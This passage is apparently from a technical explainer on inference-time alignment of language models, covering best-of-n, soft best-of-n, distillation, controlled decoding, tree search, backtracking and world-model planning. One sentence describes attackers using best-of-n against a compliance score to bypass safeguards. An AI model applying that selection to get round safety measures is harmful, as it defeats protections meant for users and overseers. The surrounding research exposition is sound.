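$$p^*(y)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}.$$

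Solving the first equation for $r(y)$ and substituting the result into $J$ gives

$$J(p)=\tau\ln Z-\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$, and the divergence in the second is zero only when $p=p^*$. So $p^*$, the KL-regularised optimum, is the unique solution. Its probability for each response is the reference probability times $e^{r/\tau}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

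Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, but the optimum also depends on their size. Suppose two responses score at the 0.98 and 0.99 quantiles, and the second scores five points higher. Best-of-64 raises the odds of the second relative to the first by a factor of $(0.99/0.98)^{63}\approx 1.9$. The optimum with $\tau=1$ raises them by a factor of $e^5\approx 148$.

Developers can't sample from $p^*$ directly, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible text. Generating text token by token doesn't avoid this problem, because each token's exact probability requires a sum over all continuations (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*). Developers can only approximate $p^*$, either by training or by selecting from samples.

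### How close best-of-n comes to the optimum

The two distributions coincide when $nq^{n-1}$ is proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, which means that

$$r(y)=b+\tau(n-1)\ln q(y)$$

for some constant $b$. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient when scores are continuous and never tie. The best responses must all score close to the maximum $b$, with a long tail of much worse ones below. No ordinary reward model is likely to fit this exactly, and one that fitted it for $n=16$ would need a different $\tau$ for $n=64$.

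In simplified models, the difference per token becomes negligible for long texts. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, consider a toy language model that draws each token independently from the same distribution, with a reward that is a sum over tokens. They allow a divergence of $\delta$ nats per token for a text of $m$ tokens and set $n=e^{m\delta}$. As $m$ grows, the KL divergence between best-of-n and the optimum, divided by $m$, tends to zero. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the proof to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of previous ones, with rewards that depend on adjacent stretches of text.

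This result has limited use in explaining practice. At 0.1 nats per token, a text of 100 tokens needs about 22,000 samples, and one of 500 tokens needs more than $10^{21}$. Most reward models also score an answer as a whole, so an error in the last line can make an otherwise good answer score poorly, which a sum of local rewards doesn't capture.

Simulations with realistic numbers of samples are more informative. Yang and colleagues generated random distributions and rewards over more than 1,000 possible outcomes. The divergence between best-of-n and the optimum was at most 0.01 nats for every $n$ up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, the divergence was larger but still below 0.5 nats.

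An example in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that best-of-n can earn a lower average reward than the optimal distribution with the same KL divergence from the model. The model has three possible responses, with probabilities of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 returns the middle response half the time, although it is only slightly better than the worst, and the average reward is 0.24. The optimal distribution with the same divergence, 0.42 nats, returns the best response about a third of the time and averages 0.32. Best-of-n approaches the optimum only at around 50 samples, when it almost always finds the best response.

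Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, argue that preference data establish an order more reliably than a scale, so the natural objective is the win rate rather than the average score. Replacing the reward with its quantile $q(y)$ in the derivation of the optimum gives a distribution proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{c\,q(y)}$, where $c$ sets how strongly it favors high quantiles. Best-of-n wins almost as often as this optimum at the same divergence from $p_{\text{ref}}$. The difference is largest at $n=2$, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the optimum wins about 67.6%. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that the win rate is the wrong objective when a large improvement should count for more than a small one.

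### Soft best-of-n

The only setting in best-of-n selection is $n$, which controls both the number of candidates and how strongly the output favours high scores. Soft best-of-n separates the two. The program samples $n$ candidates and scores them as before, but then picks candidate $i$ at random with probability

$$\frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{r_j/\tau}}.$$

Suppose three candidates score 1, 2 and 4. Their probabilities are 4%, 11% and 84% with $\tau=1$, and 20%, 27% and 53% with $\tau=3$. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the rule becomes ordinary best-of-n. When $\tau$ is very large, it amounts to taking one sample from the reference model.

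If $\tau$ stays the same while $n$ grows, the output distribution approaches the KL-regularised optimum for that $\tau$. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence of the optimum from the soft best-of-n distribution is at most

$$\frac{1}{n}\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{2\tau}\right).$$

With $\tau=0.5$ and 64 samples, the bound is about 0.02 nats. With $\tau=0.1$, the bound is 86 nats, which is useless, and reducing it to 0.01 nats would take about 550,000 samples. A low $\tau$ puts most of the optimum's probability on the very best responses, and a small sample may not contain any of them.

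Best-of-Poisson, introduced by Khalaf and colleagues, has only one setting, the mean $\mu$ of a Poisson distribution. It draws a number from that distribution, adds one, and runs ordinary best-of-n with that many samples. Averaging $nq^{n-1}$ over the random $n$ gives a factor of $(\mu q+1)e^{\mu(q-1)}$, which is close to an exponential in $q$. When proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats above that of the optimum with the same average reward. A uniformly distributed reward is in effect a quantile, so this is the optimum for the win rate, which ordinary best-of-n already approaches closely. Both methods are also useful when the reward model is unreliable, since their settings can be adjusted to weaken selection gradually.

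### Early results with human judges

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), from OpenAI, was among the first papers to test selection against a learned reward. The researchers collected 64,832 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Their reference models, built like GPT-3, had learned to summarize by imitating summaries that people wrote of their own posts. In the main experiments, the researchers trained these models further with reinforcement learning. People preferred summaries from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation.

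Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n selection to compare scoring rules. They sampled summaries and picked the best according to either a reward model or ROUGE, an older measure of how much wording a summary shares with a human-written one. Labellers then judged the selected summaries. As the number of candidates grew, quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level with ROUGE than with any of the reward models. The language model and selection method stayed the same, so the difference must come from the scoring rule.

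The study also casts doubt on ranking candidates by the language model's own probability, a method people had used with GPT-3. On pairs of summaries from models trained with human feedback, labellers preferred the more probable summary at most half the time. The reward models' rankings matched labellers' preferences on 62% of such pairs, but were biased towards longer summaries. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the new version higher only 63% of the time, while other people preferred it 76% of the time. Selecting with such a model will tend to produce longer summaries than people want.

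WebGPT, an OpenAI system from 2021, applied best-of-n to question answering with a web browser. A version of GPT-3 learned from human demonstrations to search, follow links, collect quotations and write an answer. A reward model trained on human comparisons then chose among 64 complete attempts. Judges preferred the selected answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the most popular Reddit answers to the same questions 69% of the time. Selection also improved answers more than reinforcement learning did. Judges preferred best-of-64 answers to single attempts 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning.

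The WebGPT researchers suggested that selection helped because the web is unpredictable. With 64 attempts, the system could visit many more pages and evaluate what it had found afterwards. Luck affected which pages turned up, but this did not create an optimism bias, because the system returned the answer from the lucky attempt itself and did not have to repeat the same actions and get the same result.

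### Use in 2025 and 2026

AI companies have since used similar methods to improve results on difficult tasks. When Anthropic announced Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that the model scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, and 82.0% with additional computation. For the higher figure, the system made several attempts at each bug in parallel, discarded those that broke the project's existing tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. The tests catch some errors that a learned scorer might miss, and they leave fewer attempts to score.

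In 2026, Johan Land built a system for ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, that searched for candidate solutions with language models and then used models as judges to choose among them. This resembles best-of-n selection, but the search is more elaborate than drawing independent samples, and the judges replace a single reward model.

Attackers can also use best-of-n. If the score measures how fully an answer complies with a harmful request, best-of-n selects the answer where the model's safeguards worked least well. Beirami and colleagues cite work that bypassed language models' safeguards this way.

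### Cost and distillation

Best-of-n multiplies the computation needed for every answer. If an answer has 500 tokens, best-of-64 generates 32,000 tokens, discards 31,500 of them and runs the reward model 64 times. Parallel generation reduces the waiting time but not the computation. Reinforcement learning instead requires a lot of computation up front. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) to train their 6.7-billion-parameter model this way, but the trained model could then answer with a single sample.

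Distillation combines the two approaches by training a model to reproduce the best-of-n distribution. The most direct version is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which developers collect the winning responses for many prompts and train the model to imitate them. Meta used it for Llama 2, its 2023 language model. With unlimited data, the result would match best-of-n exactly, but imitation may need a great deal of data, partly because it ignores the losing responses. Gui and colleagues fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the best of eight responses to each prompt and saw only marginal improvement.

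Their own method, BoNBoN, also uses the worst response in each group. The quantile formula determines how strongly a model that matches best-of-n should favour the best response over the worst. Compared with the reference model, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities should rise on average by

$$(n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{k},$$

which is about 18 for $n=8$. Training towards this target alone has a loophole, because a model can reach the right ratio by making both responses less probable, as long as the worst one falls further. The lost probability then goes to other texts, often very long ones. BoNBoN closes the loophole by combining the ratio target with direct imitation of the winners.

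In tests on dialogue and summarisation, BoNBoN came closer to best-of-n than the other training methods did. Some of those methods reached similar win rates only by nearly doubling the average response length, which the estimated KL divergence did not reflect. The tests show that a trained model can nearly match best-of-n selection. However, the same reward model labelled the training data and judged the results, so the tests don't show what happens when that model is wrong.

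Variational best-of-n, by Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, minimises the KL divergence of the trained model from the best-of-n distribution. Substituting the quantile formula gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_n)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})-(n-1)\sum_y p(y)\ln q(y)-\ln n.$$

Minimising this divergence is the same as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, with a reward of $(n-1)\ln q(y)$ and $\tau=1$. A developer can therefore use standard training methods after converting each score into an estimated quantile, for example by comparing the response with a batch of reference samples. BOND, from Google DeepMind, also trains on quantile estimates, but combines this divergence with its reverse. The first mainly penalises the model for giving responses that best-of-n would rarely return, and the reverse penalises it for missing responses that best-of-n would return often.

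Distillation is less flexible than selecting from samples, which lets a developer change $n$ or replace the reward model at any time without the further training a distilled model usually needs. The limit on how much more probable a response can become holds only if the distilled model matches the best-of-n distribution exactly, which training does not guarantee.

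## Search over partial texts

Best-of-n selection generates every candidate to the end, including those that go wrong in the first line. If a toy model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and only texts without a c are good, then about one in 430,000 of its 32-letter texts will be good. A program that checked each letter as it appeared and redrew any c would need 1.5 draws per letter on average, or 48 in total.

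This example comes from *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025), which also describes the general pattern. When a program samples by accepting or rejecting finished texts, the number of texts it must draw grows with the largest factor by which the target distribution raises the probability of any complete text. When it accepts or rejects one step at a time, the number of draws grows with the largest factor for a single step, multiplied by the number of steps. With a factor of 2 at each of 32 steps, sampling step by step takes about 64 draws, while sampling finished texts can take about 4 billion texts.

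A correct proof is easy to recognise, but it is much harder to tell whether the opening of a proof is good. The planner therefore needs a value function, which takes a partial text and estimates the reward that the finished text will receive.

### Scoring a prefix

One way to estimate the value of a prefix is to complete it many times with the reference model and average the rewards. Repeating this at every step takes too much computation, so developers usually train a network to predict the result. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways to train this network. FUDGE trains it to predict a text's final score from each of the text's prefixes. The paper's own method, CD-Q, trains it to match the average of its own estimates one token later, weighted by the reference model's probabilities, and uses the actual reward only for finished texts.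 When the reward was the length of the response, FUDGE's predictions were much noisier than CD-Q's.

Work on mathematical reasoning often uses a process reward model, which scores each step of an answer. Some of these models learn from people's judgements of whether each step is correct, but a step's correctness is not quite the same as its value. For example, restating the question accurately is correct but does little to improve the chance of solving the problem.

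An ordinary reward model is a poor substitute, because it is usually trained on complete texts. Language models also struggle to judge unfinished work. *Non-myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning* found that GPT-3.5's scores for partial plans in a simulated household had a correlation of only 0.13 with human ratings, rising to 0.29 when the model also saw three predicted further steps. On school mathematics problems, Llama-3 8B, a small model from 2024, gave the first wrong step about the same score as a correct one, and its scores reflected the mistake only a few steps later.

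### Sampling the optimum one token at a time

With the right value function, a program can sample exactly from the KL-regularised optimum $p^*$, which gives each response its reference probability times $e^{r/\tau}$, rescaled. Write $y_{\leq t}$ for the first $t$ tokens of a response. The soft value of this prefix is

$$V_\tau(y_{\leq t})=\tau\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(y)/\tau}\,\big|\,y_{\leq t}\big],$$

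where the expectation is over completions by the reference model. When $\tau$ is very large, the soft value is close to the average reward of the completions. As $\tau$ approaches zero, it approaches the best reward that any completion can reach.

To find the probability of a prefix under $p^*$, we add up the probabilities of all its completions, which gives

$$p^*(y_{\leq t})=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y_{\leq t})\,e^{V_\tau(y_{\leq t})/\tau}}{Z}.$$

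Dividing this by the same expression for the prefix one token shorter removes $Z$:

$$p^*(y_t\mid y_{<t})=p_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})\,\exp\!\left(\frac{V_\tau(y_{\leq t})-V_\tau(y_{<t})}{\tau}\right).$$

So the program multiplies each token's reference probability by the exponential of the change in soft value divided by $\tau$.

Suppose a model starts its answer to a mathematics problem with algebra half the time and with a rough estimate otherwise. Algebra leads to a full solution, with reward 4, one time in ten, and to a wrong answer, with reward 0, the rest of the time. The estimate always earns 1. With $\tau=1$, the soft values are

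$$V_\tau(\text{algebra})=\ln(0.1e^4+0.9)\approx 1.85,\qquad V_\tau(\text{estimate})=1,$$

and the soft value of the empty answer is about 1.51. The program therefore starts with algebra with probability $0.5\,e^{1.85-1.51}\approx 0.70$. After algebra, it raises the probability of the full solution from 0.1 to $0.1\,e^{4-1.85}\approx 0.86$. Overall, it gives the full solution 60% of the time, the estimate 30% and a wrong answer 10%, exactly as $p^*$ requires.

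The average reward after algebra is only 0.4, so a planner that used average rewards would favour the estimate. The token-by-token method of Mudgal and colleagues would do this, because it multiplies each token's probability by the exponential of the average final reward. With the same $\tau$, it would start with algebra only 35% of the time. The average is calculated as if the reference model will write the rest of the answer alone. Favouring algebra here isn't optimism bias, because the program will improve the second step too, and the soft value includes that improvement.

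The soft value is usually infeasible to compute, for the same reason that $p^*$ was. All the methods below approximate it, and they differ mainly in how much they rely on the approximation.

### Selecting block by block

Controlled decoding (Mudgal et al.) can also apply best-of-n to short blocks. The program samples $K$ continuations of $M$ tokens each, keeps the one with the highest estimated value and continues from there. Each block adds at most $\ln K-(K-1)/K$ nats to the KL divergence from the reference model. With $K=6$, that is 0.96 nats, so a three-block answer can diverge by up to about 2.9 nats, roughly what the formula gives for best-of-50. The program effectively searches 216 combinations of blocks but generates only as many tokens as six complete answers.

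The experiments were consistent with this calculation when the reward was response length. With a small version of Google's PaLM 2, block selection with $K=6$ produced responses of about the same length as best-of-50, at a similar KL divergence and with about an eighth of the compute to generate them.

The saving was less impressive when the reward measured helpfulness and harmlessness. Block selection still clearly outperformed the reinforcement learning methods, as judged by a larger PaLM 2 model, but did not match ordinary best-of-n. The same was true for summaries. The value function was probably the weak point. Mudgal and colleagues used it to predict which of two finished responses people had preferred, and it was right 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model. Shorter blocks, which require more decisions based on estimates made early in a text, also gave worse results,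 as one would expect if those estimates are unreliable.

Block selection has some practical advantages. A user can start reading after the first block, whereas best-of-n has to finish every candidate first. A value function trained for one PaLM 2 model worked with larger ones without retraining. Block selection can also be applied to a model already trained on preferences, where $K=8$ achieved a similar trade-off to $K=32$ with the original model, at a total divergence of about 5 nats.

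### Beam search and particle methods

Block selection commits to one prefix after every block. Beam search, which the Trajectory Transformer uses to plan, keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring prefixes. A promising prefix can therefore stay in the search for a while even if others score higher at first, although the remaining prefixes may soon be minor variations on the same beginning.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reported that beam search guided by a process reward model beat best-of-n at small compute budgets but lost to it at large ones. A larger search is more likely to find prefixes that the reward model scores too high, so increasing the budget does not always help.

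Particle methods replace the strict cut-off with a random one. In twisted sequential Monte Carlo, the program keeps a population of prefixes, called particles, and extends each with the reference model. It gives each extended prefix the weight

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{V_\tau(y_{\leq t})-V_\tau(y_{<t})}{\tau}\right),$$

then draws a new population with probabilities proportional to these weights. Good prefixes tend to be copied and bad ones tend to disappear, but a prefix with a slightly lower score still has a chance.

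With 100 particles in the mathematics example, about 50 start with algebra and 50 with the estimate. The first resampling changes this to about 70 with algebra and 30 with the estimate. Around 7 of the 70 then reach the full solution by chance. Their weights are so high that the second resampling leaves about 60 full solutions, 10 wrong answers and 30 estimates, which are the proportions under $p^*$.

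If the value estimates are wrong, the final weights can still correct for the errors, because they use the actual reward of the finished text. This works reliably only with enough particles. A small population may lose every good prefix, and later resampling can't bring them back. Beam search can also lose good prefixes, but it has no similar guarantee that a larger beam will fix the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which an algorithm designed to maximise reward gets less reward than one designed to sample, even though both use the true value function.

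### Monte Carlo tree search

*Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) introduces PPO-MCTS, a version of Monte Carlo tree search guided by the value network from PPO training. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trains this network alongside the language model, and developers usually discard the network after training.

Each node in the tree is a prefix $u$, and each branch adds a token $a$ to form the prefix $ua$. Before choosing a token, the program runs simulations, each with four stages.

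1. Selection. Starting from the current prefix, the program repeatedly follows the branch with the highest value of
$$Q(u,a)+c\,p(a\mid u)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(u)}}{1+N(ua)},$$
until it reaches a prefix it has not explored. Here $Q$ is the estimated value of the branch, $p$ is the language model's probability, $N$ counts visits and $c$ controls how much the program explores.
2. Expansion. It adds branches for the most probable next tokens.
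3. Evaluation. The value network scores the new prefix. If the text is complete, the program uses its actual reward.
4. Backup. The program updates the visit counts and average values of all the prefixes on the path back to the start.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one ...", which the program has to continue positively. The language model's most probable next token is "bad". Suppose "bad" has probability 0.6, an estimated value of 0.3 and 8 visits, while "person" has probability 0.1, an estimated value of 0.5 and one visit. With 10 visits to the prompt and $c=1$, the selection scores are

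$$0.3+0.6\times\frac{\sqrt{10}}{9}\approx 0.51,\qquad 0.5+0.1\times\frac{\sqrt{10}}{2}\approx 0.66,$$

so the next simulation explores "person". As its visits accumulate, the second term shrinks, and "person" keeps its lead only if the value estimates stay high. After the last simulation, the program chooses a token according to the visit counts, giving more-visited tokens a higher probability.

With 50 simulations per token, tree search raised the share of continuations with the desired positive sentiment from 52% to 87%. Best-of-50 stayed at 51%, but this was a weak comparison because it used the value network to select the best sample. If each sample had even a 10% chance of being positive, 50 samples would include a positive one 99.5% of the time, and a good sentiment classifier could find it. The result suggests that the value network was poor at ranking finished texts. Tree search partly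 avoided this problem by using the actual rewards of finished texts.

The search also reduced the highest toxicity among 25 continuations of a prompt by 34% on average. For a chatbot trained to be helpful and harmless, human judges preferred the search's responses by only five percentage points. In the sentiment task, replacing the value network with the reward model lowered success and fluency, and using the value network without a tree did much worse. By a simple estimate, the search slows generation by a factor of twice the number of simulations per token, so 50 simulations would make it about 100 times slower. Reusing parts of the tree for the next token reduces the slowdown somewhat.

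### Lookahead with sampled futures

Predictive-Decoding, the method in *Non-myopic Generation*, scores continuations of a partial text rather than the partial text itself. At each step, it samples several continuations of a few steps each, scores them and picks one at random, favoring those with higher scores. It then keeps only the first step of that continuation and samples again, as in model-predictive control.

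*Non-myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning* compares this method with several others on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama-3 8B generated the answers, and every method except generating a single answer used the Math-Shepherd reward model. Among the methods compared, guided decoding is a partly random form of beam search, while Tree of Thoughts and A* search explore trees of reasoning steps.

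| Method | Generation cost (trillion operations) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 5.6 | 70.4% |
| Best-of-n | 44.5 | 85.9% |
| A* search | 71.6 | 83.6% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 84.5 | 82.0% |
| Predictive-Decoding | 182.3 | 87.9% |
| Guided decoding | 276.2 | 86.5% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 360.0 | 85.5% |
| Predictive-Decoding, larger budget | 360.5 | 89.9% |

Best-of-n, with about eight answers per problem, achieved almost four-fifths of the largest gain with an eighth of the computation. Tree search used eight times as much computation as best-of-n and was no more accurate. These results fit well with Branwen's guess in 2021 that sampling and criticising answers might already capture most of the benefit. However, best-of-n levelled off with more computation, while Predictive-Decoding continued to improve. This is almost the reverse of what Snell and colleagues found for beam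 search. The two comparisons used different search methods and reward models, so neither gives a general rule for when search is worth the extra computation.

Predictive-Decoding can also work without a reward model, by scoring each future with the language model's own probability. This raised GSM8K accuracy from 71.3% to 78.5% but used about 21 times as much compute as a single answer. Taking the most common of eight answers reached 80.9% with eight times the compute. On MATH, a collection of harder competition problems, Predictive-Decoding did better than this vote, scoring 34.0% against 31.8%. Taking a vote among eight Predictive-Decoding answers reached 40.3% but used about 170 times as much compute as a single answer.

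Lookahead depth can matter more than these averages suggest. Increasing it from one step to six raised the solve rate on a set of short programming tasks from 45% to 57%, but raised accuracy on GSM8K by only 1.5 points.

### How errors accumulate

A planner that uses a value function at every step can make a mistake at every step. Rohatgi and colleagues return to the letters a, b and c to show this. A correct planner avoids c and writes a and b equally often. Suppose a planner's value function, on the exponential scale $e^{V_\tau/\tau}$, is exact except that it overestimates every prefix ending in a by 10%. The planner then writes a with probability $1.1/2.1\approx 0.524$.

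This drift is barely noticeable in a short text. But in a text of 10,000 letters, the planner writes about 5,240 a's instead of 5,000, when the normal variation is only about 50. Almost every text it produces would be very unusual for a correct planner, even though no estimate is wrong by more than 10%. Avoiding the drift would require the error to shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the text's length.

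A delay in the value estimate can be worse than a small bias. In another example, a model writes 0s and 1s at random, and the reward is the share of 1s. With the chosen $\tau$, 73% of the tokens are 1s at the optimum. If the value estimate is always one token behind, it gives the same score whether the next token is 0 or 1, so the planner writes 1 only half the time, like the reference model. One token later, the estimate shows whether the last choice was good, but a planner that only moves forward can't use this.

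### Backtracking

VGB, the method Rohatgi and colleagues propose, can delete tokens as well as add them. Let $\hat w(u)$ be the program's estimate of $e^{V_\tau(u)/\tau}$ for a prefix $u$. At each step, it chooses among these moves:

- add token $a$, with weight $p_{\text{ref}}(a\mid u)\,\hat w(ua)$;
- delete the last token, with weight $\hat w(u)$.

If the current prefix has an estimated value of 0.8 but the weights of all its extensions add up to only 0.2, the program deletes the last token with probability 0.8. The low total suggests that the prefix's estimated value was too high.

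If we multiply the weights by the reference probability of the current prefix, moving from $u$ to $ua$ and moving back have the same weight, $p_{\text{ref}}(ua)\,\hat w(ua)$. In a random walk with this property, the time spent at each point is proportional to the total weight of its connections. A finished text $y$ has only one connection, to the prefix one token shorter. If the program uses the actual reward for finished texts, the weight of that connection is $p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}$, which is proportional to $p^*(y)$. After enough steps, the finished texts therefore appear in the right proportions even if the estimates for prefixes are wrong, though those errors affect how long the walk takes.

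If every estimate is within a fixed factor of the true value, the number of steps needed grows roughly with the square of the text's length. When the estimates are exact, the walk moves forward and backward equally often, so progress is slow. The walk may also stop in the middle of a text. Restarting it until it ends on a finished one raises the total to roughly the cube of the length, but a modified version brings this back to the square. At that rate, a text of 1,000 separate tokens takes on the order of a million steps, while a text of 20 blocks takes a few hundred, though each step takes more work.

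Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB mainly on small problems. With trained value functions, it came closer to $p^*$ on the letter task than a planner without backtracking, and the advantage grew with length. When Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, wrote tests for Python functions, backtracking gave a more accurate distribution of test lengths but made little difference to their variety. The same model wrote sentences without the letter "e". A planner that only bans the letter can reach a partial sentence that is hard to continue well, and GPT-4o-mini judged the sentences written with backtracking more coherent. These improvements usually required more computation, and none of the experiments involved long chains of reasoning.

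Backtracking corrects the value function's errors relative to the reward at the end of the text, which in practice is the proxy reward. If the reward model overrates confident nonsense, VGB will still sample it in the proportion that $p^*$ assigns.

### Why maximising likelihood leads to repetition

A search can also use no reward model and look for the text to which the language model assigns the highest probability. This works reasonably well for short answers with a fixed form. Beam search of this kind raised Llama-3 8B's GSM8K accuracy from 71% to 78%. In open-ended writing, the search tends to produce text that repeats the same word or sentence indefinitely.

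Branwen called this the repetition trap and found it troubling. If deeper search produces worse text, more computation can't be used to improve quality, and it becomes unclear what the model's probabilities mean. He also saw no sign that the problem was disappearing in larger models. Image models that predict pixels in sequence didn't seem to have it, so he doubted that predicting one piece at a time made it unavoidable.

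The blogger nostalgebraist replied that the predictions inside the loop are probably correct. A person would eventually stop repeating a phrase, but would not have written a page of repetitions in the first place, so after such a page another repetition is likely. The loop starts when a misstep makes the text slightly too repetitive. This makes the next repetition more likely, which makes the text stranger still and leaves repetition as the only obvious continuation. On this account, larger models should make the first misstep less often but continue existing loops just as confidently. Branwen answered that larger models may seem to repeat less because people use sampling methods designed to prevent repetition, such as ignoring the least probable tokens.

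The improbable first step should keep a search over whole texts out of the loop, as another participant suggested, but only when the texts are short. Suppose entering a loop has a probability of one in a million, after which each repeated token has probability 0.99, while each token of ordinary text has probability 0.5. Entering the loop lowers the log probability by $\ln 10^6\approx 13.8$ nats. Each later token lowers it by 0.01 nats in the loop and 0.69 outside it, so the loop becomes the more probable text after about 20 tokens. A search for the most probable long text will therefore return the loop, even though sampling from the model would almost never enter it.

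This arithmetic supports nostalgebraist's view that the predictions can be sensible while the search result is useless, though it doesn't explain why image models seemed to be immune. It also shows why planners should not treat likelihood as the goal. PPO-MCTS uses the language model's probabilities to decide which branches to explore, and the values to decide which are good. Sampling from $p^*$ also avoids the problem, since a loop that the reference model enters once in a million texts remains very rare unless the reward model strongly favours it.

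## Planning with predicted replies and observations

A program that searches over partial texts writes the final text itself. An agent that shops on a website or talks to a customer also needs a dynamics model to predict the pages and replies it will receive. Papers on such agents usually call this model a world model.

Most of these agents use model-predictive control, with web pages or replies as the predicted states. At each step, a language model proposes a few actions. The same model or a second one predicts the observation that would follow each action, and a scorer rates the predicted results. The agent takes the highest-rated action, reads the real observation and starts again.

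Suppose an agent has to order a phone charger that arrives by Friday. On a page of search results, it considers two actions and samples four predictions of the outcome of each. A prediction scores 1 if the predicted outcome completes the task, 0.5 if it is on track and 0 if it is a failure.

| Action | Predicted results and scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Press "Buy now" beside the cheapest charger | arrives Friday (1); arrives next week (0); arrives next week (0); out of stock (0) | 0.25 |
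| Filter the list by delivery date | several suitable chargers (0.5); several (0.5); one (0.5); none (0) | 0.375 |

"Buy now" has the best single prediction, but the filter has the higher average score. An agent that chose an action by its best single prediction would show optimism bias. If the predictions about the filter are wrong, the agent has wasted a click, whereas if those about "Buy now" are wrong, there is a parcel to return. The step takes one call to a language model to propose the actions, eight to predict and eight to score, compared with a single call for an agent that takes the first action it generates.

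### Reasoning via Planning

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early system of this kind, RAP (Reasoning via Planning). RAP uses separate prompts to make one network, Meta's LLaMA-33B, serve as both an agent that rates or proposes actions and a dynamics model that predicts their results.

Its main test was Blocksworld, a set of puzzles about rearranging stacks of coloured blocks. A state is a plain description of which block is on which and what the hand is holding. A program lists the legal moves. When the search tries a move, the language model writes what changes. For example, if the move is to pick up the brown block, the model writes that the hand now holds the brown block and that the block is no longer on the table. The program then adds the new facts to the description and deletes the outdated ones.

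RAP can combine several rewards:

- the log probability that the language model gives to the action;
- the model's confidence in the predicted state, measured by sampling the prediction several times and taking the share of the most common answer;
- the probability of "Yes" when a prompt asks the model whether the step is correct;
- a rule written for the task, which in Blocksworld counts how many of the goal's conditions the predicted state meets.

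For Blocksworld, RAP's reward combines the language model's probability for an action with a task-specific heuristic. Monte Carlo tree search then looks for a sequence of moves with a high reward. The search works much as in PPO-MCTS, except that RAP uses the language model's probability in the reward instead of in the rule for selecting branches. RAP also has no value network. To estimate the value of a new state, it tries several actions, predicts their results, and continues with the action that has the best immediate reward, repeating these steps until it reaches the goal or a depth limit.

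The table shows the share of puzzles solved, grouped by the minimum number of moves needed to solve them. In the first three rows, the model writes out a plan without searching.

| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one plan | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, any of ten plans correct | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4, one plan | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| RAP, 10 search iterations | 100% | 86% | 26% |
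| RAP, 20 search iterations | 100% | 88% | 42% |

The second row is best-of-10 with a perfect scorer, and it fails on almost all puzzles longer than two moves because LLaMA-33B rarely writes a correct plan for the scorer to select. RAP solves many more puzzles with the same model, partly because a program rules out illegal moves. GPT-4 did almost as well as RAP on the hardest puzzles with a single plan, no search and no list of legal moves, which makes RAP's advantage over GPT-4 less impressive than it looks.

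Hao and colleagues also ran the search with different rewards. It solved 88% of the puzzles with both rewards, 46% with action probability alone, 21% with the goal count alone, and 2% with no reward. Predicted states are therefore of little use if the search has no measure of which ones are good. The goal count is weak by itself because meeting one condition too early can block another. In one puzzle, the model's first attempt put the orange block on the red one, as the goal required, which made the other condition impossible to meet. RAP made the same mistake at first but tried other moves in later iterations.

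Apart from the goal count, these rewards all come from the language model that proposes the actions. A separately trained reward model adds outside information from thousands of human choices. RAP's rewards need no such data, but they tend to share the proposing model's mistakes. A model that assigns a high probability to a wrong step may well answer "Yes" when asked whether the step is correct. Repeated sampling measures consistency, and a model can make the same mistake consistently. With self-evaluation as the only reward, RAP solved 14% of the puzzles. Adding self-evaluation to the other two rewards raised the score from 88% to 91%. The goal count comes from outside the model, but the program applies it to predicted states, so a wrong prediction can make a failed plan appear to reach the goal.

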